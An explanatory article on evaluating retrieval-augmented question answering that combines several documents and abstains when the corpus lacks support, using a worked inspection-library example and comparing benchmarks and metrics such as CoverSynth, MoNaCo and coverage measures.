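# Testing whether AI question answering combines several documents and admits when none supports a claim

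## What the test has to reveal, and why a count of right answers does not

Document question answering means answering questions from a fixed collection of texts (the corpus), such as a company's contracts and emails or a hospital's guidelines. Most systems that do this use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and a language model writes the answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual reason for this design: a model's training cannot have covered a client's files or yesterday's news, and a model without the relevant text tends to invent an answer.

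Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, the search step scores passages against it by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both. A selection step then reorders the candidates and drops those that look useless, because language models make poorer use of long, noisy input. The model receives the question with the remaining passages, writes an answer, and in many systems attaches a citation to each sentence. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of these steps. In an agent, the model decides whether to search again, which words to use, and when to stop. Any of these steps can fail, and the user sees only the finished answer.

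### Twelve documents and one question

The possible errors are easier to see in a small invented example. A company has a library of twelve documents, and a manager asks, "Which plants failed a safety inspection in 2025, and what did each repair cost?"

| Document | Content | Gold document |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Leeds failed its inspection | yes |
| D2 | Porto failed its inspection | yes |
| D3 | Turin passed its inspection | no |
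| D4 | Email: Gdansk failed its inspection | yes |
| D5 | Invoice: Leeds repair, 40,000 euros | yes |
| D6 | Invoice: Porto repair, 65,000 euros | yes |
| D7 | Copy of D4 | no |
| D8 to D12 | Irrelevant | no |

The Gdansk repair cost is not in the library, so the right answer consists of three plants, two costs, and an admission that the documents don't include the third cost. Real tests pose the same kind of problem on a larger scale. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), for example, has 500 questions about a synthetic company library of 500,000 documents from nine kinds of source.

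The last column of the table is the test makers' own record. Gold documents are the ones they have recorded as needed to answer the question, and source recall is the share of those that the system found. Suppose the search returns D1, D2, D3, D5, D6 and D8. It has found four of the five gold documents, so source recall is 0.80. Precision, the share of the returned documents that are gold, is four out of six, or 0.67. The usual way to combine precision P and recall R is their harmonic mean, called F1:

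F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 here. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't easily inflate its score by doing well on only one. A system that returns all twelve documents has perfect recall but a precision of 0.42. Its F1 is 0.59, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.71. The same arithmetic works on the items in an answer. If three plants failed and a reply lists Leeds, Porto and Turin, two of them correctly, its precision and recall are both two thirds.

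The gold record can penalize a system unfairly. If the search returns the duplicate email, D7, instead of D4, the model still has enough information to name Gdansk, but source recall falls to 0.80. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by judging the retrieved text itself. A set of retrieved documents is sufficient context if it contains enough to answer the question, whether or not anyone has recorded those documents as gold. D1, D2 and D7 are sufficient to identify the plants that failed, and adding D5 and D6 covers two of the costs. No set of documents in the library is sufficient for the Gdansk cost. Test makers can also repair the gold record by pooling, which means collecting the documents that several search systems return and judging the relevance of each. At least one of those systems would very likely return D7.

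The manager's question also mixes two structures, parallel and bridge. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for a question by its breadth (the number of pieces of evidence) and its depth (the number of steps that depend on an earlier one). A parallel question has a breadth of more than one and a depth of zero, so a system can find D1, D2 and D4 in any order or all at once. In a bridge question, one document supplies the key needed to find the next, so a chain of b pieces has depth b − 1. The test makers intend the question about costs to work this way, with D1 supplying the name Leeds, which leads to the invoice D5. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* does not yet include such sequential questions but lists them as future work.

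A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without combining the documents the question was meant to require. For example, the narrower question "What did the repair cost at the Portuguese plant that failed its inspection?" is meant to make the system go from D2 to D6. But a system that reads only D6, a repair invoice for Porto, still gets the right answer of 65,000 euros.

A useful unit for marking the written answer is the nugget, a small fact that a complete answer should contain. The example has five nuggets: three failed inspections and two costs. The answer should also admit that no document gives the third cost. This item differs from a nugget because no document states it, so a marker can confirm it only by knowing the whole library. The marker may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model used to mark answers, statements or documents.

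### Supported and true

One or more documents support a statement when together they establish it. D5 supports "the Leeds repair cost 40,000 euros". D5 and D6 together support "the repairs at Leeds and Porto cost 105,000 euros in total", which no single document supports.

The corpus can fail to support a true statement or support a false one. Suppose the system adds that the Gdansk repair cost 30,000 euros, a correct figure that the model learned from a news report during training. Nothing in the corpus supports that statement. Now suppose whoever wrote email D4 confused two plants and Gdansk in fact passed. The corpus then supports "Gdansk failed", even though it is false. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow for this second case by defining context as sufficient when it yields a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. They do so because a system in use has no answer key and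 can check its reply only against the text it is given.

Correct answers that the documents do not support are common enough to distort a score. When Joren and colleagues gave leading 2024 models insufficient context, the models still answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases. Some answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and many came from what the models already knew. Those models are old now, but test makers still face the problem. Citations do not solve it because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a model may cite a source for something it already knew.

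A question is unanswerable if the corpus cannot answer it as worded. One example is "What did the Gdansk repair cost?", which the system should meet with abstention, declining to answer because support is missing. Another is "Why did Turin fail its inspection?", which has a false premise. The manager's original question calls for partial abstention, in which the system should give everything the documents establish and withhold one number.

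### Three failures behind one score

Three hypothetical systems each get the manager's question wrong. System A misses the email and its copy. System B finds all five gold documents but makes up a cost for Gdansk. System C also finds all five but declines to answer.

| System | Answer | Source recall | Nuggets | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leeds 40,000; Porto 65,000 | 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
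| B | Leeds 40,000; Porto 65,000; Gdansk 30,000 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| C | Declines to answer | 1.00 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

A strict marker, who demands the complete right answer, gives all three systems zero. A lenient marker, who checks only that the two known costs are present, passes A and B and fails C. An engineer cannot tell from either score whether to work on the search, the writing or the rule for abstaining. The three answers also affect the manager differently. After A's answer, she does not know that a third plant failed. After B's answer, she may put an invented figure into a budget. C's answer wastes her time, and if that happens often she will stop using the system.

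*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) found that commercial products with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how often they answered without support. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept these as a test of abstention. They loaded the same corpus into products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai and asked every question three times. When the products answered, they were right 97.0 to 98.0 percent of the time. On the 18 questions without an answer in the corpus, CustomGPT.ai's product still answered in 16.7 percent of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2 percent and Google's in 98.1 percent.

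Counting right answers over all the questions rewards the last of these. Google's product had the highest plain accuracy, 96.8 percent, against 94.8 for OpenAI's and 86.6 for CustomGPT.ai's. Of its 53 replies to questions that the corpus could not answer, 33 were correct, and all 33 count toward its plain accuracy. The CustomGPT.ai product showed the opposite failure, abstaining on 11.1 percent of questions although only 1.8 percent lacked an answer in the corpus. Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable because the search had failed. But in pilot runs, a third of that product's failures were abstentions even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

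These numbers need care because Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai and used only 18 questions. With so few, the difference between 16.7 and 22.2 percent could easily be chance, though the gap between those figures and Google's 98.1 percent is too large for the small sample to explain. The prompts also differed. Those for the OpenAI and Google products included an explicit instruction to decline when the documents held no answer, and the one for the CustomGPT.ai product did not, which if anything makes Google's result look worse. The experiment did not test whether the products could combine evidence, since each question had just one document behind it. System A's failure, a correct but incomplete list, could hardly arise there.

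When an answer is wrong, the test has to reveal which step failed. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the search may not return the evidence, the system may drop the evidence when it packs the selected passages into the model's input, or the model may have the evidence and still answer wrongly. Better source recall does not guarantee better answers. In the paper's experiments, fetching more passages made the evidence more likely to be present, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined.

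One way to separate the causes is to keep the question constant and change what the model gets to read. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for fourteen models on hard scientific questions, each with a small, fixed set of papers. The models averaged 55.9 percent with no documents and 62.9 percent with only the relevant ones. Adding unhelpful papers on the same topic lowered the average to 51.2 percent. The distracting papers caused that 11.7-point drop, but somebody who saw only the last figure might blame the models' reasoning or the difficulty of the science. The averages will date quickly, since the strongest model, GPT-5.2, lost only 0.3 points to the distractors, but the procedure will probably stay useful for longer. For the inspection library, it would mean asking the manager's question with no documents, then with the five gold documents,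 then with all twelve.

### Where such tests come from

SQuAD 2.0, the earlier of two 2018 datasets that supplied most of the basic parts of such a test, introduced unanswerable questions on a large scale. Its predecessor had paired each question with a Wikipedia paragraph that was certain to contain the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that crowdworkers had written to be impossible to answer from the paragraph. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, such as a company if the question asked for one. Abstaining on such a question scored 1 and any other response scored 0. Because nearly half of the test questions had no answer, a program that always abstained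 got an F1 of 48.9. The best system at the time reached 66.3 and people reached 89.5, while the same kind of system had scored 85.8 on the older version. SQuAD 2.0 tested abstention only within one supplied paragraph, where a reader can confirm in a minute that the answer is missing.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), published a few months later, added the second document. Crowdworkers saw pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and were asked to write questions that needed both, which gave 112,779 examples. Most were bridge questions that followed a hyperlink from one article to another. The rest compared two similar things, such as the nationalities of two bands, and so were parallel questions. Workers also marked the sentences that established the answer, so a test could check the evidence as well as the answer. A joint score multiplies answer precision by evidence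 precision, does the same for recall, and takes F1 of the two products, so a right answer with the wrong evidence earns little. Systems worked either with the two gold paragraphs mixed among eight distractors or with the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. With the larger collection, the baseline system's F1 fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions, most likely because a comparison question usually contains both names to search for. Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6 percent of their questions needed only one paragraph, but later experiments found that shortcuts were much more widespread than this estimate. Even so, according to Tang and colleagues, researchers still test agents almost exclusively on HotpotQA and five other established question sets.

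### Three ways to build a better test

Today's test makers disagree about what to fix first. Sharma and colleagues first choose passages that belong together, then have a model write a question that requires them, and finally alter some questions so that the corpus no longer contains the answer. They distrust collections of human-written questions because, in their measurements, these leave whole topics of a corpus untested and are often too easy to separate good systems from one another. Marking statements one by one would not solve the coverage problem, since even perfect marking can't show how a system handles topics that nobody asked about.

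In *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) use 1,315 questions that somebody might really want answered, each drawing on an average of 43.3 Wikipedia pages. They call machine-generated questions "contrived". A system could become good at answering those without becoming useful to a historian or a plant manager. The same doubt applies to statement-by-statement tests that use machine-generated questions.

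That last description fits the 2025 exercise at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) automatically turned clusters of related search queries into 105 long requests. They put their effort into the marking, checking each sentence of an answer against the document it cites and using nuggets to measure how complete the answer is. From this point of view, the other two approaches are weak because they rely on a short answer key. A reply can match the key on Leeds and Porto and still contain an invented cost for Gdansk, which only a check of that sentence will expose.

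## The case for building questions from evidence chosen in advance

Test makers who choose the documents first know which ones a good answer draws on before any system sees the question. If they then change the question so that the library no longer contains the answer, they also know that the system should not simply answer. Test makers who start with a real question from a manager have to search the library to find out which documents a good answer draws on and whether the library contains an answer at all, and nobody can read 500,000 documents for each question.

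The argument is strongest for a private library just before launch. No users have asked anything yet, so there is no log of questions to sample. Confidentiality often keeps crowdworkers away from the files, and experts are expensive. Sharma and colleagues at the data company Scale AI point to a benchmark that took 12,000 hours of annotation. Their generator, CoverSynth, needs only the documents. It also lets the test maker choose the mix of questions. Real users may seldom ask a question with a false premise, but a test maker can write thirty of them and measure how well a system handles them.

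### From documents to a question

CoverSynth splits each document into passages. A language model reads them and infers a "lens", which describes what to look for in this library, and several personas, which describe likely users and how they phrase things. A model then uses the lens to list the concepts in each passage, and these become the points of a graph. The program links each concept to its 15 nearest neighbours in meaning, if they are similar enough, and adds links where one passage refers to another. Leiden, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the graph into communities of closely linked concepts. In the inspection library, one community would probably contain plants, inspections and repairs, which would bring D1 and D5 together although one is a report and the other an invoice.

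Within a community, a planning model looks for sets of two to four passages that must be combined to answer a question, passages that make competing claims, and single passages that state a self-contained fact. The available passages limit the question's breadth and depth. Only a chain of passages adds depth, because only a chain tests whether a system can use what it has just read to decide what to look for next.

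The drafting model receives the passages, a persona and one of eight intents, such as checking compliance or comparing two things. It writes a question and copies out the exact words that support the answer. Suppose D1 gives a reason for the Leeds failure, a worn pressure valve, and the invoice D5 doesn't mention the valve. An item for a maintenance manager might look like this:

| Field | Content |
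|---|---|
| Question | How much did we spend fixing the plant that inspectors failed over a valve? |
| Answer | 40,000 euros |
| Gold quote from D1 | "Leeds failed its inspection because of a worn pressure valve" |
| Gold quote from D5 | "Repair work at Leeds: 40,000 euros" |
| Breadth and depth | 2 and 1 |
| Link the question must not name | Leeds |

A program that uses no language model then checks that each quote appears in its source, character for character. If the model got even one word of the invoice wrong, the quote fails. This check rules out invented evidence, but a genuine quote may still not answer the question.

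Language models handle the rest. For the realism check, a model takes the role of the persona and rejects questions about paperwork ("Which document gives the Leeds repair cost?") and questions more elaborate than a busy person would type. A verifier then judges whether the quotes suffice, whether each one contributes, and whether the question gives too much away. "How much did we spend fixing Leeds?" would fail as a bridge question because a system could go straight to D5. CoverSynth admits a question q with quotes s1 to sb according to this rule:

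A(q) = g_real ∧ g_ground(s1) ∧ … ∧ g_ground(sb) ∧ g_verify

Each g is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and ∧ means "and", so one misquoted source is enough to reject the question. The drafting model gets at most two attempts to repair a draft before the program discards it. Softer checks can send a question back for rewording but can't reject it. They look for questions that share too many words with the source, since a system could find the passage by keyword without understanding it.

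### One edit makes the question unanswerable

Each accepted question can serve as the starting point for an unanswerable one. CoverSynth changes one thing, so the new question looks as natural as the old one and differs from it in a known respect. The edits fall into four failure families, shown here with the valve question:

| Failure family | Edited question | Wanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported by the corpus | How many days was the plant that inspectors failed over a valve closed? | Abstain and explain why |
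| False premise | How much did we spend fixing Turin after it failed its inspection? | Correct the premise |
| Underspecified | How much did we spend fixing the plant that failed its inspection? | Ask which plant |
| Ambiguous | How much did we spend fixing the coastal plant that failed its inspection? | Ask whether the user means Porto or Gdansk |

To make a question unsupported, the program can change the entity, property, condition, time or scope. Unsupported questions are the only family with no gold documents. The false-premise question, for example, has D3 as a gold document because it shows that Turin passed. The maker can also place the defect at the beginning, middle or end of a chain and choose how obvious it is, using a scale that CoverSynth takes from an earlier dataset, RefusalBench.

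Two language models then check the edited question. The direct verifier checks that it has the intended defect, for instance that no document gives the length of the closure. The adversarial solver tries to answer the question from the corpus. CoverSynth keeps the question only if the verifier confirms the defect and the solver finds no answer.

The opposing assignments guard against a verifier that is too easily satisfied, but they protect less against an error common to both. In the published experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote and judged the questions. If it overlooks the same memo in both roles, an answerable question enters the test as unanswerable, and a system that finds the memo loses a point. People can also disagree about which behaviours are wanted. In reply to the underspecified question, some managers would rather get the Leeds and Porto costs straight away than be asked which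 plant they mean.

### Measuring what a test leaves out

A maker who chooses the evidence also chooses what to ignore, and an average score hides that choice. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, another paper from Scale AI, work out the size of the error. Divide all possible questions into groups. Let μk be the system's average score on group k, wk that group's true share of the questions, and ŵk its share of the test. Then the test's average is off by

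bias = Σ (ŵk − wk) μk

Suppose managers ask about inspections and repairs equally often, and a system scores 0.9 on inspections and 0.5 on repairs. Its true average is 0.70, but a test with nine inspection questions for every repair question gives 0.86. Adding more questions in the same proportions doesn't reduce this bias of 0.16.

Nobody knows the true shares before launch, so Klearman and colleagues measure whether a test covers every part of the library. Sharma and colleagues use two of these measures, both of which start by clustering the documents by topic. The zero-query proportion is the share of clusters with no questions. Sufficient corpus coverage is the share of documents in clusters with at least five questions.

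Suppose the twelve documents form three clusters: safety (D1 to D7), travel (D8 to D10) and training (D11 and D12). A test has twelve questions, nine on safety, three on travel and none on training. One of the three clusters has no questions, so the zero-query proportion is 0.33. Only safety has five or more questions, and it contains seven of the twelve documents, so sufficient coverage is 7/12, or 0.58. If the maker instead writes four questions for each cluster, the zero-query proportion drops to 0, the best possible value, but sufficient coverage also drops to 0, the worst possible value. With so few questions, the maker has to choose between asking about every topic and testing some of them properly.

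Sharma and colleagues add attribute diversity, which concerns kinds of question. It sorts the items into 32 cells (eight intents, one file or several, one hop or several) and measures how evenly they are spread:

AD = −Σ p log p / log 32

Here p is the share of items in a cell. The result is 0 if all items are in one cell and 1 if every cell has the same number. A test split equally between two of the 32 cells gets log 2 / log 32, or 0.2. CoverSynth uses coverage to guide which questions it writes next, choosing documents that have few questions and setting quotas for depth and for each failure family.

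Existing tests leave large gaps. In NFCorpus, a widely used medical collection, Klearman and colleagues found 26 clusters that held 17.3 percent of the documents but received 1.1 percent of the questions. The topic of immune cells had 122 documents and one question. Sufficient coverage was 11 percent, and a generated question set of similar size raised it to 53 percent.

Uniform coverage still requires a choice of weights. Klearman and colleagues compared two search models on 1,000 resampled versions of the NFCorpus questions. OpenAI's model beat Cohere's in 32.2 percent of them when every question counted equally, and in 63.3 percent when every cluster counted equally. A company that buys the winning model is relying on one of those weightings, even if no one chose it deliberately.

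### What the generated questions revealed

Sharma and colleagues generated 128 to 150 questions for each of five collections: IBM support notes (TechQA), fictional company policies (RepLiQA), wiki pages from EnterpriseRAG-Bench's invented company, US federal regulations, and legal documents sorted by client. They compared these with the questions that already came with the first three collections and, for the regulations and legal documents, with questions from another generator, MiRAGE.

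CoverSynth's question sets had an attribute diversity of 0.77 to 0.91, against 0.35 to 0.70 for the comparison sets. CoverSynth's sets missed at most 18 percent of clusters, while the comparison sets missed 31 to 59 percent. Their sufficient coverage was higher on four collections but lower on the legal documents, at 0.76 against 0.99. These results mostly confirm that the generator works as designed, since its designers measured the same coverage they had built it to increase.

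Questions that every system gets right don't help anyone choose between them. In one comparison, researchers tested nine systems on TechQA and RepLiQA. Three were plain search programs, and the other six were agents made by running three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, from weakest to strongest) in two agent frameworks. The researchers counted the questions for which every system cited every gold document in every repeat. On RepLiQA, that happened for 118 of 130 human questions (91 percent) and 12 of 100 generated ones. On TechQA, it happened for 50 percent of human questions and 23 percent of generated ones.

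Much of the RepLiQA gap probably comes from the number of gold documents. Each human-written RepLiQA question has a single gold passage, whereas 72 of the 100 generated questions draw on several documents, which gives a system more chances to miss one. Such questions also exist without CoverSynth, since 43 of the 53 answerable EnterpriseRAG-Bench questions in the study cite several documents. The 91 and 12 percent figures are therefore good evidence for using multi-document questions, but weaker evidence for having a machine write them.

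The generated questions also separated the Claude models better than the human questions did. Three pairs of models, tested with two frameworks on two collections, gave 12 comparisons. The score was based on the overlap between the passages a system cited and the gold quotes. On the generated questions, the stronger model led in all 12 comparisons, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was always entirely above zero. On the human questions, the interval was entirely above zero in 4 comparisons and included zero in 7. The weaker model was ahead in the other.

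A test may separate systems reliably but measure the wrong ability. Sharma and colleagues write that seeing the models rank in the expected order doesn't establish that the test is valid. They ran the newer Opus 5.5 once, and it scored slightly below Opus 5 on both generated sets (0.48 against 0.50, and 0.42 against 0.44) but slightly above it on the human TechQA questions (0.47 against 0.43). The newer model may be no better at this task, or the generated questions may fail to detect an improvement. Adding this agent and two others to the panel cut the generated sets' average advantage in ranking consistency by about half, and the confidence interval for that advantage just included zero.

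A single accuracy figure would hide how unevenly the six agents handled different kinds of unanswerable questions. They recognised 85 to 100 percent of the false premises, but on RepLiQA none recognised more than 42 percent of the underspecified questions or 64 percent of the ambiguous ones. Those two rates are rough because they rest on 12 and 13 questions, but the agents did even worse on TechQA's seven questions of these kinds. The scoring covers only the agent's verdict on whether the question was answerable, so an agent could pass and still ask the user a useless question.

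### Whether the gold evidence is needed

The case for choosing evidence first depends on the chosen evidence being right. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5 as the reader. Sufficiency is the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from the gold quotes alone. Uniqueness is the share of those questions that it gets wrong when it sees only three similarly worded passages from elsewhere. Leave-one-out necessity is the share of gold quotes whose removal makes the reader answer incorrectly. In each cell below, the first number is for CoverSynth and the second is for the existing questions.

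| Check | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | TechQA | RepLiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Uniqueness | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.97 |
| Necessity | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.67 / not comparable | 0.49 / not comparable |

CoverSynth did better on sufficiency in all three collections. In the other four comparisons, the existing questions did better in three and tied in one. Even the sufficiency figures are a little worrying, because a strong reader failed on 30 percent of the wiki questions although CoverSynth's verifier had approved every question as answerable from its quotes.

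Necessity matters most for a test of combining documents, and it was only 0.49 to 0.67 across all five collections. The reader could lose a gold quote and still answer correctly between a third and half of the time. This happens partly because the reader sees only the remaining gold quotes. Without the D1 quote, the reader of the valve question sees a single invoice, for Leeds. It will probably answer 40,000 euros because no other figure is available, and the check will count D1 as unnecessary. A system searching the whole library also finds the Porto invoice and needs D1 to choose between them.

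But this can't be the main explanation for RepLiQA, which tied for the lowest necessity, because only 11 of its 100 answerable questions were chains. Redundant quotes in parallel questions are the more likely cause. Questions with just one quote also raise the average, since removing that quote nearly always leaves the reader unable to answer. Necessity is therefore probably even lower for questions with several quotes.

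The gold record may also be incomplete. In one of the agent frameworks, Opus 5's average precision on the wiki pages was 0.95 for the existing questions and 0.52 for the generated ones. The generated questions may be harder, or the additional documents Opus 5 cited may also support the answers but be missing from CoverSynth's record. The uniqueness check would miss most such documents because it tries only three passages per question.

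### Two other ways to start from the evidence

The makers of other datasets, including MuSiQue and CRUMQs, put more effort into blocking shortcuts. Huang, Velcin and Kessaci (2025) use a simple filter in *Towards Multi-Document Question Answering in Scientific Literature*. To build their dataset, MDA-QA, they grouped machine-learning papers that cite one another into communities of 2 to 13 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write questions that draw on at least two papers. A model then tried to answer each question from each supporting paper on its own. They kept the question only if the original answer was better than all of these attempts, which reduced the set from 8,573 questions to 6,804. Reviewers checked 200 of the remaining questions by hand and approved 198.

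The filter removes questions that one paper can answer, but not those that a model can answer without any papers. GPT-4o scored 0.19 without documents on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. With ten retrieved papers, it scored 0.19 or 0.20, depending on the search method. Its score on another measure, METEOR, rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Either GPT-4o already knew much of this literature or measures of word overlap are too crude to detect what the papers added. Test makers could check whether a model can already answer the questions by running them without documents before including them.

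*MDBench* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) alters facts to make a model's memory less useful. GPT-4o edits a Wikipedia table, writes a question about it, and then turns each row into a separate document. In one example, Belgium leads Turkey by 600 showings to 200. The edit adds another 500 for Turkey on a later date, so a reader must add two rows to see that Turkey now leads with 700.

The makers use the table, a compact record of the facts behind each answer, to filter out inconsistent questions. Only about 32 percent of the drafts survived, and a trained annotator judged 87 percent of the survivors valid. A person checked 300 of the 1,000 published questions. If the 87 percent rate holds for the other 700, about one in eight of those is faulty. The documents are also invented, so a good score on them is only indirect evidence about a company's own files, a drawback that CoverSynth avoids.

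### Whether the scores carry over to real use

If a generated test is a good substitute for human questions, it should at least rank systems in the same order. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) checked this in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* on four collections, with about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each. When the systems differed only in their search settings, such as how many passages they fetched, the two rankings mostly agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, the rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed.

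The study is small, with four or five systems per ranking, and it used old models and simple questions with none of CoverSynth's checks. Still, its generated questions were unreliable for telling language models apart, which is where CoverSynth's results are strongest. But CoverSynth scores the passages a system cites, so a model's writing style should matter less.

The disagreement may arise because a model does well on questions it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found this effect mainly in machine translation. It grew when the model also marked the answers, and was large enough that each model ranked itself first. For MDBench, GPT-4o edited the tables, wrote the documents, filtered the questions and marked the answers. It also had the highest exact-match score, but it led OpenAI's o1 by less than one point, and o1 came first when partial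 answers earned credit.

In the CoverSynth experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and all six agents ran on Claude, so no agent had the advantage of answering questions written by its own model. A company that used the same method to choose between a GPT system and a Claude system would have to consider whether the questions favored the GPT system.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated questions with questions from the intended users, students at a university faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The search step placed the right source among its first five results for 82 to 90 percent of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for 53 to 55 percent of the student questions that had an identifiable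 source.

The configuration that scored highest on the generated questions combined keyword search with search by meaning. On the student questions it scored 0.527, while the same software without keyword search scored 0.545. That difference of three questions is too small to show that the combined search was worse, but it no longer had a lead and took 1.7 times as long per query. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would also have scored 0.545.

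The students' questions were short and clustered on a few pages. The academic calendar accounted for a quarter of those with an identifiable source, yet the generated set had no questions about it. Of the 322 student questions, 157 had no single source page because they were too vague or needed personal details or live data. One weakness of the comparison is that people may write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

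CoverSynth would probably match these students' questions more closely than Gemini Notebook's default settings did. Its realism check discourages long, over-precise questions, and its underspecified items resemble some of the students' vague requests. But its personas also come from the documents, and its schedule moves on to whatever has had few questions so far. In Warsaw, it would produce few questions about the calendar and many about pages that hardly any student opens.

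## The case for starting from questions people really ask

A person or model that writes a question from a passage already has the answer and the library's wording. An employee with a problem often doesn't know what terms the library uses or whether it contains an answer, and she types as little as she can. The Warsaw students sent in questions such as "Session end date?" and "Timetable?". Kucia and Gawlik report that the students' questions averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated ones.

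A page is easier to find when the question shares its wording. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about web pages, roughly half in wording close to the page and half in distant wording. A keyword search for the pages had a mean average precision of 0.56 for close wording and 0.20 for distant wording, where 1 means the right page always came first. A search by meaning would probably suffer less. Since the model wrote both kinds of question, test makers can evidently tell a generator to avoid the documents' vocabulary, but they need real questions to learn how often users avoid it.

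Test questions worded differently from real ones can also change which search system a company buys. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with three generated sets of 1,000. One of the five search methods tested, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then looks for articles that resemble it. On the real queries, a plain search by keywords and meaning found at least one document 72.2 percent of the time and HyDE 86.4 percent, a gain of 14.2 points. On generated keyword phrases, the gain was 32.9 points. HyDE did better on both sets, but it took 96 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 37 for the plain search. A company might accept that wait for a gain of 33 points but not for 14.

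Hussain and Nielbo probably overstate the gap between generated and real queries when they report that over 90 percent of generated queries need a language model's help with the search, against 27.8 percent of real ones. The 27.8 percent are the queries for which the plain search found nothing. Methods that used a language model found documents for 93 to 95 percent of generated queries, so the plain search must have found documents for about 61 percent of the keyword phrases. Counting the same way, about 39 percent of those phrases would need help.

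The Danish and Warsaw results also differ on keyword search. Adding it did not improve results on the students' short questions, but on the real Danish queries, the search that included it found documents 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for search by meaning alone. A rule of thumb about short questions therefore can't replace a sample of questions from the library's own users.

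### How MoNaCo's questions came about

Logs contain few questions that need dozens of documents. Wolfson and colleagues point out that people avoid typing such questions into search engines, and most conversations with AI systems are private. To build MoNaCo, they asked 24 crowdworkers to write questions that would interest one of 28 imagined characters, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Each worker received a short description of the character, seven keywords and five sample questions meant for other, unrelated characters, but no answers or evidence. The evidence for one of the resulting questions, "Which Nobel Prize category has the fewest number of Asian-born recipients?", is spread across 871 Wikipedia pages.

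Nobody could be expected to answer that in one sitting, so four experienced workers broke the questions into steps. The manager's question about inspections might become:

1. List the company's plants.
2. Did each plant in step 1 fail a safety inspection in 2025?
3. Keep the plants for which the answer is yes.
4. What did the repair cost at each plant in step 3?

People answer steps 1, 2 and 4, and a program carries out step 3 and fills in the plant names. With four plants, there are eight small questions: one for the list, four about inspections and three about costs. MoNaCo's questions average 5.1 steps but 66.5 small questions, because each item on a list adds another small question.

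For each small answer, workers recorded the Wikipedia page, the section, and the sentence or table column. Two workers answered every list question. The number of items their lists shared, divided by the length of the longer list, had to be more than 0.77. Two lists of three plants with two in common would score 0.67, so a third worker would have to answer the question. For single answers, GPT-4o took the place of the second worker, and if the two answers disagreed, the question went to another person. The researchers checked the final answers themselves. After this process, 1,315 of the 1,851 questions remained.

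The remaining questions draw on 43.3 pages on average, but the median is 12, because a few very broad questions like the Nobel one raise the average. Two thirds of the evidence comes from tables, so MoNaCo is a less direct guide to answering questions from a library of emails and reports.

To test whether the questions seemed natural, Wolfson and colleagues asked 18 graduate students to guess who had written questions from nine datasets. The students attributed 20 percent of MoNaCo's questions to a machine, compared with 7 percent for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Most of MoNaCo's questions therefore seemed human-written, but the students attributed 49 percent of them to an expert rather than an ordinary user.

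### What the models scored

Fifteen models first answered without documents. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2 and a perfect score on 38.7 percent of questions. GPT-5 followed at 60.1. Every model had lower recall than precision, so incomplete lists lowered their scores more than wrong items did. Wolfson and colleagues still reported o3's result as the best when they presented the work at a conference in July 2026, but all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

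Two of the models then answered with documents:

| Documents supplied | GPT-4o, F1 | Llama 3.1-405B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| All the gold evidence | 58.7 | 58.8 |
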